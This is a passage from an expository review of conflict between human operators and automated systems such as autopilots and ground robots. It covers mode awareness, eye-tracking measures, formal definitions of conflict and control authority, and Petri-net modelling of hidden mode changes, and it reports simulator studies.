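# Conflict between human operators and automated systems, and persistence with a failing action

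## Operators, automation and how their performance is measured

*Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook on modern cockpit equipment, describes a light-aircraft pilot who pushes the control column forward to descend while the autopilot is in altitude-hold mode. To keep the aircraft at its present height, the autopilot moves the pitch trim (the setting that holds the nose up or down without effort from the pilot) in the opposite direction. The column gets heavier, the pilot pushes harder, and the trim moves further. The FAA advises pilots to leave the autopilot alone or switch it off, and never to "help" it. Some autopilots have reacted to such help by running the trim to its limit, and more than a few of those flights ended in a total loss of control and a crash.

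An operator is a person who controls or supervises a machine, and automation is any system that takes control actions or decisions on its own, from an autopilot to a robot's planning software. The two are in conflict when their goals or actions are incompatible in a way that matters to the outcome. Since the early 2000s, a research group in Toulouse has argued that conflict makes operators persevere, meaning that they continue an action after it has stopped being appropriate, despite available signs that it should change. In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) claimed that an operator in such a conflict will do anything to reach the current goal, even at the expense of the mission. They tested this claim on thirteen people driving a ground robot. Much of the direct evidence comes from this one group and from samples of about that size,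 so the claim is less certain than its wording suggests.

### Supervisory control

Most of the operators in this research do supervisory control rather than continuous steering. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening when necessary, and learning from experience.

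Suppose the pilot of a light aircraft wants to use the autopilot to climb from 5,000 to 7,000 feet. The pilot chooses the new altitude and a climb rate of 500 feet per minute, enters both, and presses the buttons that start the climb. For the next four minutes or so, the pilot only has to manage engine power and watch. If the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, the pilot has to find out why and may have to take over.

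Sheridan lists diagnosis before intervention, but nothing in the cockpit enforces that order, and the pilot who pushed against the trim intervened first. Operators of the ground robot that Dehais and colleagues used can also take over without understanding what it is doing. In supervised mode, the robot drives itself from one waypoint to the next, but any movement of the joystick gives the operator control until they let go.

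### Modes, alarms and protections

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operating state with its own behaviors, goals and priorities. To understand a mode, a person needs to know at least its goals, how it turns inputs into outputs, and what will make the system switch to another mode.

A simple autopilot has several modes. Heading mode flies a compass heading that the pilot has selected and does not follow any route stored in the navigation computer. If the pilot does nothing, it will fly that heading until the fuel runs out. Altitude hold keeps the aircraft at a given barometric pressure, which in practice means a given height. Vertical-speed mode keeps a chosen rate of climb or descent. A mode can also be armed, meaning that it will take effect once some condition is met. During a climb to 7,000 feet, for example, vertical-speed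 mode is engaged and altitude hold is armed. Near 7,000 feet, the autopilot goes through a short "capture" phase and switches from vertical-speed mode to altitude hold without any action from the pilot.

The pilot follows these changes on a mode annunciator, a line of abbreviations on the instrument display. The FAA describes one version that shows engaged modes in green and armed modes in white, but some simpler units do not distinguish between them. The US regulation for airliners, the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, is stricter. It requires manufacturers to show the current mode, the armed modes and any automatic transitions. It does not accept the position of a selector switch as an indication, because a switch shows what the pilot last asked for, which may no longer be what the autopilot is doing.

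A mode display works only if the operator looks at it. Alarms are meant to draw the operator's attention to an event they are not watching for. The same US regulation requires both a visual and an auditory warning when an airliner's autopilot disengages. Under DOT (2013), the US Department of Transportation's guidance on cockpit design, warnings and cautions generally must reach the crew through at least two senses. Research equipment does not always meet that standard. For example, the ground robot in Toulouse signaled a low battery only through changes on the operator's screen.

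Alarms also change how people work. Since the early 1970s, US airliners have had to carry altitude alerts, which chime as the aircraft nears or leaves its selected altitude. According to the FAA, the alerts reduced altitude deviations overall, but some pilots began to listen for the chime instead of watching the altimeter. When they missed the chime or were distracted, they had no other check to catch the error.

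Protections go further than alarms because they intervene. The light-aircraft autopilot described by the FAA has no protection against a badly chosen climb rate. If the pilot selects a climb that the engine cannot sustain, the autopilot will raise the nose until the wing stalls. Airliner systems must include some means of avoiding unsafe speeds. Airbus aircraft have protections that stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft by hand, and Dehais and colleagues cite them as a case where automation ought to override a person for safety. Under the eCFR rule, an airliner's autopilot also may not create a potential hazard when the crew overpower it through the flight controls. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether the operator or the automation has authority over each function, meaning the power to control it to the exclusion of the other, and the operator may not remember what they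 decided.

### Why an operator may not know what the automation is doing

The equipment causes part of the difficulty. In the climb described above, the decisive mode change comes minutes after the pilot last touched anything. Changing a setting during the capture phase usually cancels the capture, and the aircraft continues climbing through 7,000 feet. On some aircraft, switching on the autopilot cancels an altitude hold the pilot has already selected. The FAA adds that two otherwise identical aircraft can have autopilots with very different functions, so what a pilot learned on one may be wrong on the other. The annunciator shows the new mode's name in a few letters, but the pilot has to work out why it appeared. When automation behaves differently from what the operator expects, researchers call it an automation surprise.

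The supervisor's role itself causes the rest of the difficulty. People who only watch a process lose track of it, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews evidence that such operators take longer to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, and that some never manage it. In one of its examples, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in clear weather after its crew, absorbed by an indicator light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

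The effect also appears over much shorter periods. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked twelve volunteers to supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its actions followed a rule. The gap between actions varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The longer people had waited, the more slowly they responded, although their answers were no less accurate. The laboratory task was very different from work in a real cockpit, but waits of a minute and a half are not unusual in flight.

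The problem persists with newer kinds of machine. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising fleets of drones, identifies the out-of-the-loop problem and mode error as the two key failures when control passes between person and machine. In aviation, an advisory circular from Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS, reports that in past cases nearly every crew either misread the automation's behavior or didn't know how to make the automation correct the error, and that crews who tried to fix the problem often made it worse. Because such reviews start from flights that went wrong, they provide little evidence of how often crews misunderstand the automation and recover without anyone hearing of it.

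Over-trust is a separate problem, though it can begin with the same ignorance. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, which results in performance failures. A complacent operator lets the automation continue doing something wrong, whereas an operator in open conflict works against the automation and may do so when it is right.

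### What degraded performance means

Dehais and colleagues give several reasons to distrust error counts (counts of departures from the prescribed task) as a measure of an operator's performance. Written procedures do not cover everything, operators sometimes replace them with safer ones, and experts make many errors but correct most of them. Studies in this field mostly look for more specific kinds of failure.

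Operators can make the wrong decision, such as continuing with a task when the situation calls for abandoning it. They can also make the right response too late, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot at 7,400 feet, 400 feet past the target. Operators also miss alarms, failing to react and often unable to recall the alarm afterwards. And they neglect other tasks, for instance by letting the airspeed drift while they struggle with the trim.

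These failures can occur separately. Ficarella and colleagues' volunteers became slower but no less accurate, so a study that measured only accuracy would have found no effect of waiting. To judge whether an operator neglected a task, we must first decide what the operator should have been attending to. The FAA teaches that flying the aircraft always comes first, so a pilot who ignores a radio call while recovering from a dive has set priorities correctly.

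### What eye movements and heart rate can show

Many of the experiments record eye movements and heart rate as well as behavior, because behavior shows that an operator failed to respond but seldom why. The eyes alternate between fixations, when the gaze rests on something, and saccades, the rapid jumps in between. An eye tracker samples the direction of gaze many times a second. Researchers divide the display into areas of interest, such as the altimeter or a battery icon, and assign each fixation to one of them. Studies of conflict repeatedly use the four measures below, which are given in the form that Dehais and colleagues used.

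| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation time | Percentage of fixation time spent on one area | A very high share suggests excessive focus on that area |
| Areas scanned | Number of different areas looked at during a period | A low number suggests a narrowed search |
| Gaze switching rate | Moves from one area to another, per minute | A low rate suggests little cross-checking |
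| Heart rate | Average beats per minute, minus the same person's average at rest | A rise suggests stress or mental effort |

The interpretations in the last column are weaker than they look, partly because a narrow scan can be a good one. In *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences*, Fu, Peña and colleagues (2026) tracked 36 pilots flying simulated instrument approaches in poor visibility. Successful approaches were associated with more compact scans and less looking outside. But *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* found that pilots with few flying hours spread their attention over fewer parts of the cockpit when a strong crosswind made the landing harder, and interpreted this as a sign of cognitive tunneling, or excessive focus. In *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance*, Brams, Hooge and colleagues (2018) compared 24 pilots with 26 non-pilots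 on a task of spotting failed instruments. The pilots found more of the failures, using shorter looks and switching their gaze more often. Whether narrowing does harm seems to depend on what it leaves out. A record showing that an operator never looked at the relevant indicator is therefore more informative than a general drop in the number of areas scanned. That number also tends to be smaller when the period is shorter.

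Long fixations with few saccades are hard to interpret because they may mean that an operator is concentrating too hard on one thing or has stopped concentrating on the task. Dehais and colleagues treat the pattern as a sign of excessive concentration. Ficarella and colleagues found it after long waits and took it as a sign that people had disengaged, perhaps because their minds were wandering. Time on task also complicates interpretation, since fixations became shorter as the session went on, while blinks became longer and more frequent. When Ficarella's team tried to predict from eye movements whether a volunteer's next response would be fast or slow, their best result was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

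The direction of a person's gaze does not reliably show what they have taken in. Merritt and colleagues cite two unsuccessful attempts to correct poor monitoring by moving the monitored display to the center of the screen. People may also see an area without fixating on it. The pilots in the study by Brams and colleagues spent more time than the non-pilots looking at the spaces between instruments, which fits the idea that experts take in a good deal through peripheral vision.

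Heart rate is the least informative measure of attention. Subtracting a resting value corrects for differences in people's normal heart rates, but it cannot separate the possible causes of a rise. Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that switching from automatic guidance to manual control would itself be expected to raise stress and workload. Operators who fight the automation are still steering by hand, while those who give way to it have stopped, so some of the difference in their heart rates would probably exist even without a conflict.

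## What counts as a conflict between an operator and an automated system

Researchers must decide when a conflict is present before they can separate its effects from those of ordinary manual work. The actions of a pilot and an autopilot fail to match many times in a normal flight, usually without consequence. The Toulouse group took its test for which mismatches count as conflicts from research on software design and artificial intelligence.

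Easterbrook (1991), in *Handling Conflict Between Domain Descriptions With Computer-Supported Negotiation*, defines a conflict as "simply a difference that matters". The paper studies people who disagree about what a new piece of software should do. In one example, two librarians describe the possible states of a library book to an analyst. One uses the state "on shelf", based on where the book is, while the other uses "available", based on whether a borrower can have it, which includes returned books that haven't been shelved yet. The two descriptions can coexist until the analyst has to decide when a book can be lent. A difference can matter because someone has to compare the two views or reason from both, because one side insists that its own view is better, or because work cannot continue without a single coherent description. The last reason often applies to aircraft, since an aircraft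 can't climb and descend at the same time.

*Conflict Ontology* (Castelfranchi, 2000) bases its account of conflict on goals. *Modélisation des conflits dans l'activité de pilotage* (Dehais, 2004), a doctoral thesis on conflict in flying, lists Castelfranchi's conditions: at least two goals contradict each other, the agents know about the contradiction, and they must give something up whichever way they choose. Choosing between a cheap, slow train and a fast, expensive flight can be a conflict, but choosing between a bath and a shower is not, because either will do.

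Building on this, Dehais defined a conflict for pilots as a state of the world in which one or more agents cannot reach an important goal. The goal may be important because survival depends on it, because a law or procedure requires it, because it is a social duty, such as arriving on time, or because people need their own actions to make sense to them.

Dehais's list of things that can block a goal includes another agent's actions, bad weather, an empty fuel tank, missing knowledge and the agent's own mistakes. A pilot alone above a fogbound airfield is therefore in conflict, although no other agent is involved. Dehais adds a narrower definition for two agents: A is in conflict with B if one of B's goals prevents A from reaching its own. *Toward a Petri Net Based Approach to Support Risk Analysis of Dissonances*, a paper on drivers and their on-board assistance systems, calls an inconsistency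 within one decision-maker a contradiction and one between several decision-makers an interference. The Toulouse group calls both conflict, and some of its best-known experiments put pilots in conflict with the weather.

### When an inconsistency becomes a conflict

Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, in *GHOST* (2003), wanted a computer to detect conflicts from flight data, so they needed a rule that a program could apply. Their rule works on four kinds of statement, each of which holds for a stated interval of time:

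- A goal is something the mission should achieve, such as landing at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse.
- A plan lists the properties that the pilot is committed to satisfying in order to reach the goal.
- A crucial condition is a hard constraint on the goal.
- An observation records what the aircraft and its surroundings are actually doing.

The program first looks for statements that cannot all be true at the same moment. It counts such an inconsistency as a conflict if it involves a crucial condition, meaning that one of the inconsistent statements shares at least one property with a crucial condition that applies at that time. In Dehais's thesis, this test is written K ∩ K′ ≠ ∅, where K is the set of properties in the statement and K′ is the set in the crucial condition.

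The authors' example is an approach to Francazal at time 1,500. The only crucial condition in force is good visibility.

| Property | Plan | Observation | Crucial? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio beacon frequency | 116 | 116 | No | Consistent |
| On the correct route | Yes | Yes | No | Consistent |
| Landing gear down | Yes | Yes | No | Consistent |
| Flap setting | 2 | 3 | No | Inconsistency |
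| Good visibility | Yes | No | Yes | Conflict |

Pilots extend flaps, which are surfaces on the wing, to fly more slowly. The pilot has extended them further than planned, which is less advisable but still allows a landing. Without visibility, however, the landing cannot succeed. The program still records the flap discrepancy because the researchers wanted to see how pilots manage inconsistencies that never become conflicts.

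The program's result depends on two human judgments. Before comparing anything, the program turns numbers into statements such as "altitude correct", using thresholds that the researchers set by interviewing each pilot. If the plan calls for 2,500 feet, each pilot decides how far from 2,500 feet still feels safe, so the same deviation can be an inconsistency for one pilot and not for another. Someone also has to decide which conditions to list as crucial. If the list had included flap setting 2, the harmless discrepancy in the table would have been a conflict.

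The landing example also involves only one agent, since it compares a pilot's plan with the pilot's own flight. The thesis labels every statement with an agent's name, so a pilot's plan can be compared with that of an air traffic controller or a flight computer.

### Two agents acting on one machine

In *What the heck is it doing?* (2012), Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais treat an autopilot as an agent because it can change some of its modes without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does. Its "goal" need only be the state its program steers toward. Two actions are incoherent if they tend to take the machine to different states. Incoherent actions are a conflict when they or their consequences matter to the mission or to safety.

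Two agents sharing control of an aircraft can come into conflict in three ways. In a logical conflict, their goals are opposed. For example, at 4,000 feet, one agent wants to climb to 6,000 and the other wants to descend to 2,000. In a physical conflict, the goals would be compatible if there were enough of some resource. For example, one agent wants a certain rate of climb and the other a certain rate of turn, but the engines do not have enough thrust for both. In a knowledge conflict, the agents have the same goal but different information. If both want to reach 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, one descends and the other climbs.

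A knowledge conflict can produce the same opposing control inputs as a logical conflict, but the remedies differ. Agents in a logical conflict have opposed goals, so they need a compromise or a rule about who gives way. If they disagree because their altitude readings differ, they need to find out which reading is correct, since a rule about who gives way could give control to the agent with the faulty reading.

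An operator and an automated system are in conflict, in this sense, when their goals or actions are incompatible in a way that matters to the outcome. This can happen without hostility or a mistake, and even when both have the same end point for the aircraft.

### Who can take control from whom

An authority conflict is a conflict over who controls a shared resource, such as a robot's steering. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish three grades of authority over such a resource, from weakest to strongest:

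- With access, an agent can use the resource to pursue a goal, but may have to wait for it.
- With pre-emptability, an agent can take the resource whenever it needs it, even if the other agent is using it.
- With a control guarantee, an agent that has the resource cannot lose it to the other agent.

An agent's authority is always relative to another agent. For example, a robot may be able to take the steering from one operator but not from another. The agents also share authority, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the robot obtains a control guarantee, the operator can no longer pre-empt it.

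Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, worked out what each pairing of grades allows. Applied to a robot's steering, their scheme gives these results:

| Operator has | Robot has | If the operator wants the steering while the robot has it | If the robot wants the steering while the operator has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | The operator waits | The robot waits |
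| Pre-emptability | Access | The operator takes it at once | The robot waits |
| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | The operator takes it at once | The robot takes it at once |
| Pre-emptability | No access | Does not arise | The robot cannot have it |

The third row describes the dangerous case. Suppose the robot is driving back to base but the operator wants to keep it beside a target.

1. The robot has the steering. The operator moves the joystick and, having the right to pre-empt, gets control immediately.
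2. The robot's program still has to reach the base, and for that it needs the steering. The operator has no control guarantee, so the robot takes the steering back.
3. The operator still has not finished with the target and still has the right to pre-empt. The situation is the same as at the start, and the operator moves the joystick again.

The rules don't end the cycle of takeovers, because each takeover leaves the other agent's goal and rights unchanged. The cycle stops only when the operator gives up, one of the two reaches its goal, or the battery runs out. Tessier and Dehais call this arrangement competition and describe the resulting behavior as inefficient or even dangerous. The 2012 experiment by Dehais and colleagues came close to competition, since operators could take over with the joystick and a low battery started a procedure that let the robot take over from them. *A Hierarchical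 Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) proposes a way to manage the transfer of control authority between a remote operator and an AI agent that drive the same robot.

Changing one entry in the table is enough to stop the alternation. If the robot has only access to the steering, the operator takes it once and keeps it. Mercier and colleagues find that a problem remains in this case. The robot's plan depended on steering it no longer has, so its software must look for another plan. An authority rule settles who steers, but the operator and the robot can still be in conflict about where the machine should go.

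For the same reason, conflict is possible even when both agents have access. Tessier and Dehais describe this combination as cooperation, because each agent waits for the other to let go, and regard every other combination in the table as a potential conflict. Equal access rules out snatching, but an operator who never lets go still prevents the robot from getting home. That is a conflict by their own definition, because one agent's goal prevents another from reaching its goal.

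Whether a case counts as a conflict also depends on what we call the resource. The light-aircraft pilot pushed on the control column while the autopilot moved the trim in the opposite direction. Each used a separate control, so they were in conflict only if the resource is the aircraft's pitch, which both controls affect. Mercier and colleagues allow for this by letting a resource be something abstract, such as a task or a constraint, as well as a piece of equipment. A designer could give either the pilot or the autopilot sole authority over each control and still let them work against each other on pitch.

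### Why the Toulouse group prefers conflict to error

The group's distrust of error counts goes back to Dehais's thesis, in which he argued that the norms behind them are an unsteady basis for measurement. Even in mathematics, two teachers can give the same paper different marks. Errors also tend to be discovered afterwards, through their consequences, which is too late for a system meant to help a pilot during the flight. Conflict looks more promising because it is a contradiction between two agents, which an observer can detect without knowing who is right. In 2012, Dehais and colleagues made the stronger claim that conflict between agents exists "without any norm or truth".

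Half of the definition can be applied without a rulebook, because a sensor can register that the pilot is pushing the nose down while the autopilot is trimming it up. The other half, deciding that the difference matters, requires someone to say what a good outcome would be. In the 2003 method, the plans and crucial conditions define that outcome, and the thesis draws them largely from flight procedures and safety rules. Dehais concedes that a conflict can itself be relative to a norm, in which case it raises the same difficulties as error. Those difficulties also arise when researchers score people's responses. In the 2012 experiment, participants had learned that they should let a robot with a low battery go home immediately, and the researchers judged their behavior against that instruction.

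The group's other complaint, that an error need not harm performance, also applies to conflict. A pilot who sees the autopilot climbing through the target altitude and disconnects it has been in conflict for a few seconds and has flown well. The writers the group took the concept from did not think of conflict as a malfunction either. Easterbrook wanted software designers to bring conflicts into the open because exploring them leads to better designs. Castelfranchi (2015), in *The cognition of conflict*, calls conflicts good and useful. Dehais's thesis argues, against a similar view held by the sociologist Georg Simmel, that the benefits of conflict arrive only in the long run, while flying is a short-term activity. The pilot who disconnects the autopilot is a counterexample. The thesis describes four accidents to show that conflict comes before trouble in the air, but this selection leaves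 out every crew who had a conflict, resolved it and landed.

Conflict is better treated separately from error, because conflict describes a situation between agents and error is a judgment on what one of them did. A pilot who tunes the wrong radio frequency makes an error even if no other agent is pursuing an incompatible goal. When the robot's battery ran low in the middle of an identification task, operator and robot were in conflict before either had done anything wrong. The title of the relevant section in the 2012 paper describes conflict as a "complementary metric to human error", which is a more modest claim than the section's argument.

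### Surprises and rejected advice

Surprise and conflict can each occur without the other, although Tessier and Dehais use "automation surprise" almost as another name for conflict between a crew and its automation. Surprise depends on what the operator expected, while conflict depends on the goals of the operator and the system. If an autopilot changes to an unfamiliar mode that happens to keep the aircraft exactly where the pilot wants it, the pilot may be surprised but has nothing to oppose. Conflict occurs without surprise when a pilot knowingly pulls against an airliner's stall protection.

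Both Toulouse papers from 2012 on authority and surprise give an example that is hard to classify as a conflict. An autopilot has disconnected, and the crew, who are not flying either, have not noticed. Nobody is controlling the aircraft, so there are no opposing actions, and the crew cannot be surprised until they find out. This gap in control is very dangerous, but it would count as a conflict only under the broad definition, in which any blocked goal is enough.

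A conflict can also begin before the surprise does. A surprise begins when the operator notices something odd, and by then the automation may have been following an incompatible plan for minutes, as can happen after a mode change that the operator did not see.

An advisory system tells the operator what to do but does not act on the controls, so an operator can reject its advice without meeting resistance. The disagreement can still have serious consequences. In July 2002, two aircraft collided near Lake Constance after a collision-avoidance system instructed one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. *GHOST* lists this as a conflict between automation and human operators, and it meets Easterbrook's definition. It was not an authority conflict, because the avoidance system could not move the aircraft. The crew had control throughout but needed to know which instruction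 to follow. According to Dehais's thesis, no procedure at the time specified this, and the rules now give priority to the avoidance system.

Sometimes automated systems contradict each other. The thesis mentions a Boeing 757 that crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996 after one system warned the crew that they were flying too slowly and another warned that they were flying too fast. The crew had to reject one of the warnings. Counting every rejected warning as a conflict between operator and automation would group this crew with people who fight a robot for control of its steering, although the two groups face quite different problems.

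### Who is right, and who knows

The definition does not depend on which agent is right, and it should apply in either case. With the low-battery robot, the automation was right. Its return to base was incompatible with the operator's wish to stay with the target, and a dead battery would have ended the mission. When a pilot pushes the nose down against a simple autopilot that is climbing too steeply for the engine, the pilot is right, and the two are equally in conflict. If researchers counted only cases in which the operator was wrong, they would find that conflict goes with bad decisions because they had defined it that way.

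Both agents can also be wrong. In the example of the two altitude readings, suppose that the aircraft is really at 5,000 feet, where both agents want it. One agent tries to descend and the other tries to climb, when neither should do anything. This is plainly a conflict, and letting either agent win would take the aircraft away from 5,000 feet.

The operator and the automation can also both be wrong. Dehais's thesis presents a conjectural reconstruction of a Crossair accident at Zurich in January 2000, in which the controller ordered a left turn, the flight computer proposed a right turn because it was shorter, and the captain followed the computer. Dehais identifies a conflict between the plan to turn left and the observed right turn. But the captain was following the computer at that point, so there was no conflict between operator and automation, and a system that detected only that kind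 of conflict would have given no warning.

The hardest case is an operator who does not know that a contradiction exists. According to Dehais, Castelfranchi's conditions exclude this case, since a contradiction that the agents are unaware of is only a potential conflict. Easterbrook includes it, counting misunderstandings as conflicts because nobody can tell a real conflict from an apparent one without looking into it. In 2015, Castelfranchi listed the existence of objective conflicts that the agents are not aware of as a question to examine.

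In practice, the Toulouse formalism follows Easterbrook. Its program compares plans with flight data and has no access to the pilot's beliefs. In the group's first simulator study, it registered a conflict when a pilot kept circling the wrong waypoint, convinced that it was the refueling area. Leaving out beliefs is sensible for detecting danger, because a pilot who is unaware of a mistake can still run out of fuel.

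Counting undetected contradictions as conflicts is a problem for the claim that conflict makes people persevere. Dehais's thesis attributes the link to stress and reluctance to give up a goal, and an undetected contradiction can produce neither. An operator who carries on without noticing anything may just lack information. The participants who persisted in the 2012 robot experiment were between these two cases. The robot's behavior surprised them, so they could tell that something was opposing them, but they said they had not noticed the low battery.

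Noticing a conflict, understanding it and ending it are therefore three separate events, and an experiment needs to record each of them. In an earlier trial with fourteen people and the same kind of robot task, Mercier and colleagues listed how long each conflict lasted and whether the participant had understood its cause. One conflict ended after 29 seconds, although the participant never understood what had caused it.

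## How unnoticed mode changes create conflicts

An operator and an automated system can conflict even when nothing has broken and each is following a sensible plan. In July 2011, Onera, the French aerospace research agency, was testing the planning software of an uncrewed helicopter called Ressac. The plan had three legs, ending at waypoints alpha, beta and gamma. As Pizziol and colleagues recounted in 2012, it began to rain during the first leg, so a safety pilot cut off the automation and took manual control to land. On the way down, the pilot happened to fly over alpha. The software had no information about the cutoff switch, so it registered the first leg as complete and moved on to the second. When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back and Ressac set off for beta. The operators expected it to go to alpha and began to panic. None of the dozen or so other team members working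 on the test interpreted the helicopter's behavior correctly.

The software had sent the ground station a message that the helicopter had reached alpha, but it arrived while the emergency had suspended the operators' normal procedure and did not change what they expected. This was a knowledge conflict about how far the plan had progressed.

### Three patterns

In Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, the Toulouse group sorts the poor designs that earlier researchers had found in accidents into three patterns:

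- The automation changes state by itself, as when an autopilot disconnects without any action from the pilot.
- The automation cancels or ignores the operator's command, so the pilot believes that a new mode is active when the old one is still running.
- One command has an unseen side effect. For example, a pilot changes how the autopilot steers left and right, and this also changes how it climbs or descends.

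In each pattern, the automation does what its designers programmed. The patterns do not always lead to conflict, and they are most dangerous when the operator lacks adequate feedback. Pizziol and colleagues call a mode change "hidden" if the system gives no feedback about it and "unseen" if the feedback exists but the pilot misses it. A hidden change is a design flaw, while an unseen change depends on where the pilot's attention is.

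The other case in the 2012 paper combines an automatic mode change with a side effect of a pilot's action. It comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew, in a simulated MD-88 airliner, had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot entered its capture phase and the armed mode disappeared from the display. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. A few seconds earlier, this would only have changed the rate of climb, but now it canceled the capture, and no armed mode remained to level the aircraft off. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain, unaware of having canceled the capture, said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet after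 the captain pressed the altitude-hold button.

The display did show the change, but nobody can read a display and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second.

### A Petri net of the pilot and the autopilot

Pizziol and colleagues wanted a way to find such traps in a design before anyone flies it. They used Petri nets, which are diagrams of a process that a computer can also analyze. A Petri net has four elements:

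- Places, drawn as circles, stand for conditions, such as "the autopilot is holding the aircraft level".
- Tokens, drawn as dots, show which conditions hold at the moment.
- Transitions, drawn as bars, stand for events that change the conditions.
- Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places.

A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow leading to that transition holds enough tokens. Firing removes tokens from these input places and adds tokens to the output places. In the nets the Toulouse group uses, firing also requires a particular event, such as a button press.

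Let m(p) be the number of tokens in place p, in(p, t) the number that transition t takes from p, and out(p, t) the number it puts there. Transition t can fire if m(p) ≥ in(p, t) for every place p. After t fires, each place p holds m(p) − in(p, t) + out(p, t) tokens.

The pilot-autopilot model uses two tokens. One marks the autopilot's actual state, and the other marks the state the pilot has reason to believe it is in, which the authors call the pilot's "objective situation awareness". They infer this belief from the pilot's actions and the feedback the pilot has perceived, rather than measuring it.

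Suppose the autopilot can be in state S1 or S2, and the pilot's and autopilot's tokens both start at S1. If the pilot commands the change to S2, a shared transition moves both tokens there. If the automation makes the change and the pilot doesn't notice, a hidden transition moves only the autopilot's token, leaving the pilot's at S1. The shared transition can then no longer fire, because it needs both tokens at S1. Such a transition is called dead.

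The autopilot that the group designed for its simulator has near-overspeed protection. If the aircraft comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed while flying level or descending, the autopilot slows it by raising the nose and climbing at 1,000 feet per minute.

1. The pilot presses the vertical-speed knob to level off. Both tokens are at "level off".
2. The speed rises to within 5 knots of the maximum. The hidden transition fires, and the autopilot's token moves to "climb".
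3. The display shows the new vertical speed in red, but the authors assume that the pilot does not notice. The pilot's token stays at "level off".
4. The shared transition from "level off" to "climb" needs both tokens at "level off", so it is dead.

Looking for dead transitions is useful because a program can find them without knowing what any of the labels mean. A person who reads the two labels at step 4 can see the contradiction, but to a computer "level off" and "climb" are only names. To detect the contradiction from the labels, it would need a list of every pair of states that contradict each other, which the authors consider hardly possible to write.

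The same test covers the other two patterns. If the automation cancels a command, the shared transition first moves both tokens to S2, and a hidden transition then returns the autopilot's token to S1. If a command has a side effect, it moves both tokens for one variable, such as heading, but only the autopilot's token for another, such as vertical speed. In both cases the two tokens end up in different states and a shared transition is dead.

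Conflict has a narrower meaning in Petri net theory. *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025) explains that two transitions are in conflict when both could fire but they share an input place, so that firing one rules out the other. The shared and hidden transitions are in conflict in this sense over the autopilot's token at S1, but the conflict between pilot and autopilot begins only when the hidden transition fires.

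A dead transition shows only that the pilot and the autopilot can no longer take a step they were supposed to take together. It does not lock the pilot out. In the simulator, pilots could still switch off the autopilot or change its settings.

### Ten pilots who knew what was coming

The analysis of the group's autopilot found three automatic mode changes that were certain to cause a deadlock, and Pizziol and colleagues built all three into a 15-minute simulator flight. They recruited ten light-aircraft pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 flying hours, from the staff of an aerospace institute in Toulouse.

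The researchers told the pilots that they would face abnormal situations. Each pilot took a 20-minute autopilot tutorial that described real flights in which similar events had confused crews. The pilots had to recall the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice. In the hour of simulator training that followed, the researchers provoked all three situations, and the pilots had to explain them and recover.

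The first conflict came just after takeoff. Air traffic control asked the pilot to accelerate to 176 knots, close to the 180-knot limit, and then to level off immediately because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The autopilot began to level off, but climbed toward the traffic when the aircraft reached the speed threshold.

The second came near the top of a climb to 11,000 feet. At 10,700 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed, and the autopilot disconnected. A disconnection normally triggers a warning sound, but this cockpit could play only one alarm at a time, and the overspeed alarm had priority. The aircraft kept climbing with neither the pilots nor the autopilot flying it.

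The third came in a descent to 5,000 feet. Air traffic control told the pilot to accelerate, which again brought the speed within 5 knots of the maximum and triggered a climb command from the protection. But the selected altitude was below the aircraft, so a climb could never reach it. A separate rule levels the aircraft off when the selected altitude and vertical speed are inconsistent, so the aircraft stopped descending.

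| | Climb toward traffic | Autopilot disconnection | Leveling off in a descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who faced the conflict | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Pilots who reacted to it in flight | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Pilots who began a relevant action | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Time to that action | 9 seconds | 3 to 37 seconds | 25 to 40 seconds |
| Pilots who solved it | 1 | 7 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first conflict by slowing down in time. Eight of the other nine climbed past the altitude where they should have leveled off, which could have led to a collision. In the debriefing, all eight said they had not noticed the mode change or the extra altitude, yet the researchers had recorded one of them as reacting to the conflict during the flight. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, question how reliably such tests measure mode awareness in drivers. Researchers who study drivers often infer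 what a person understood from how that person behaved.

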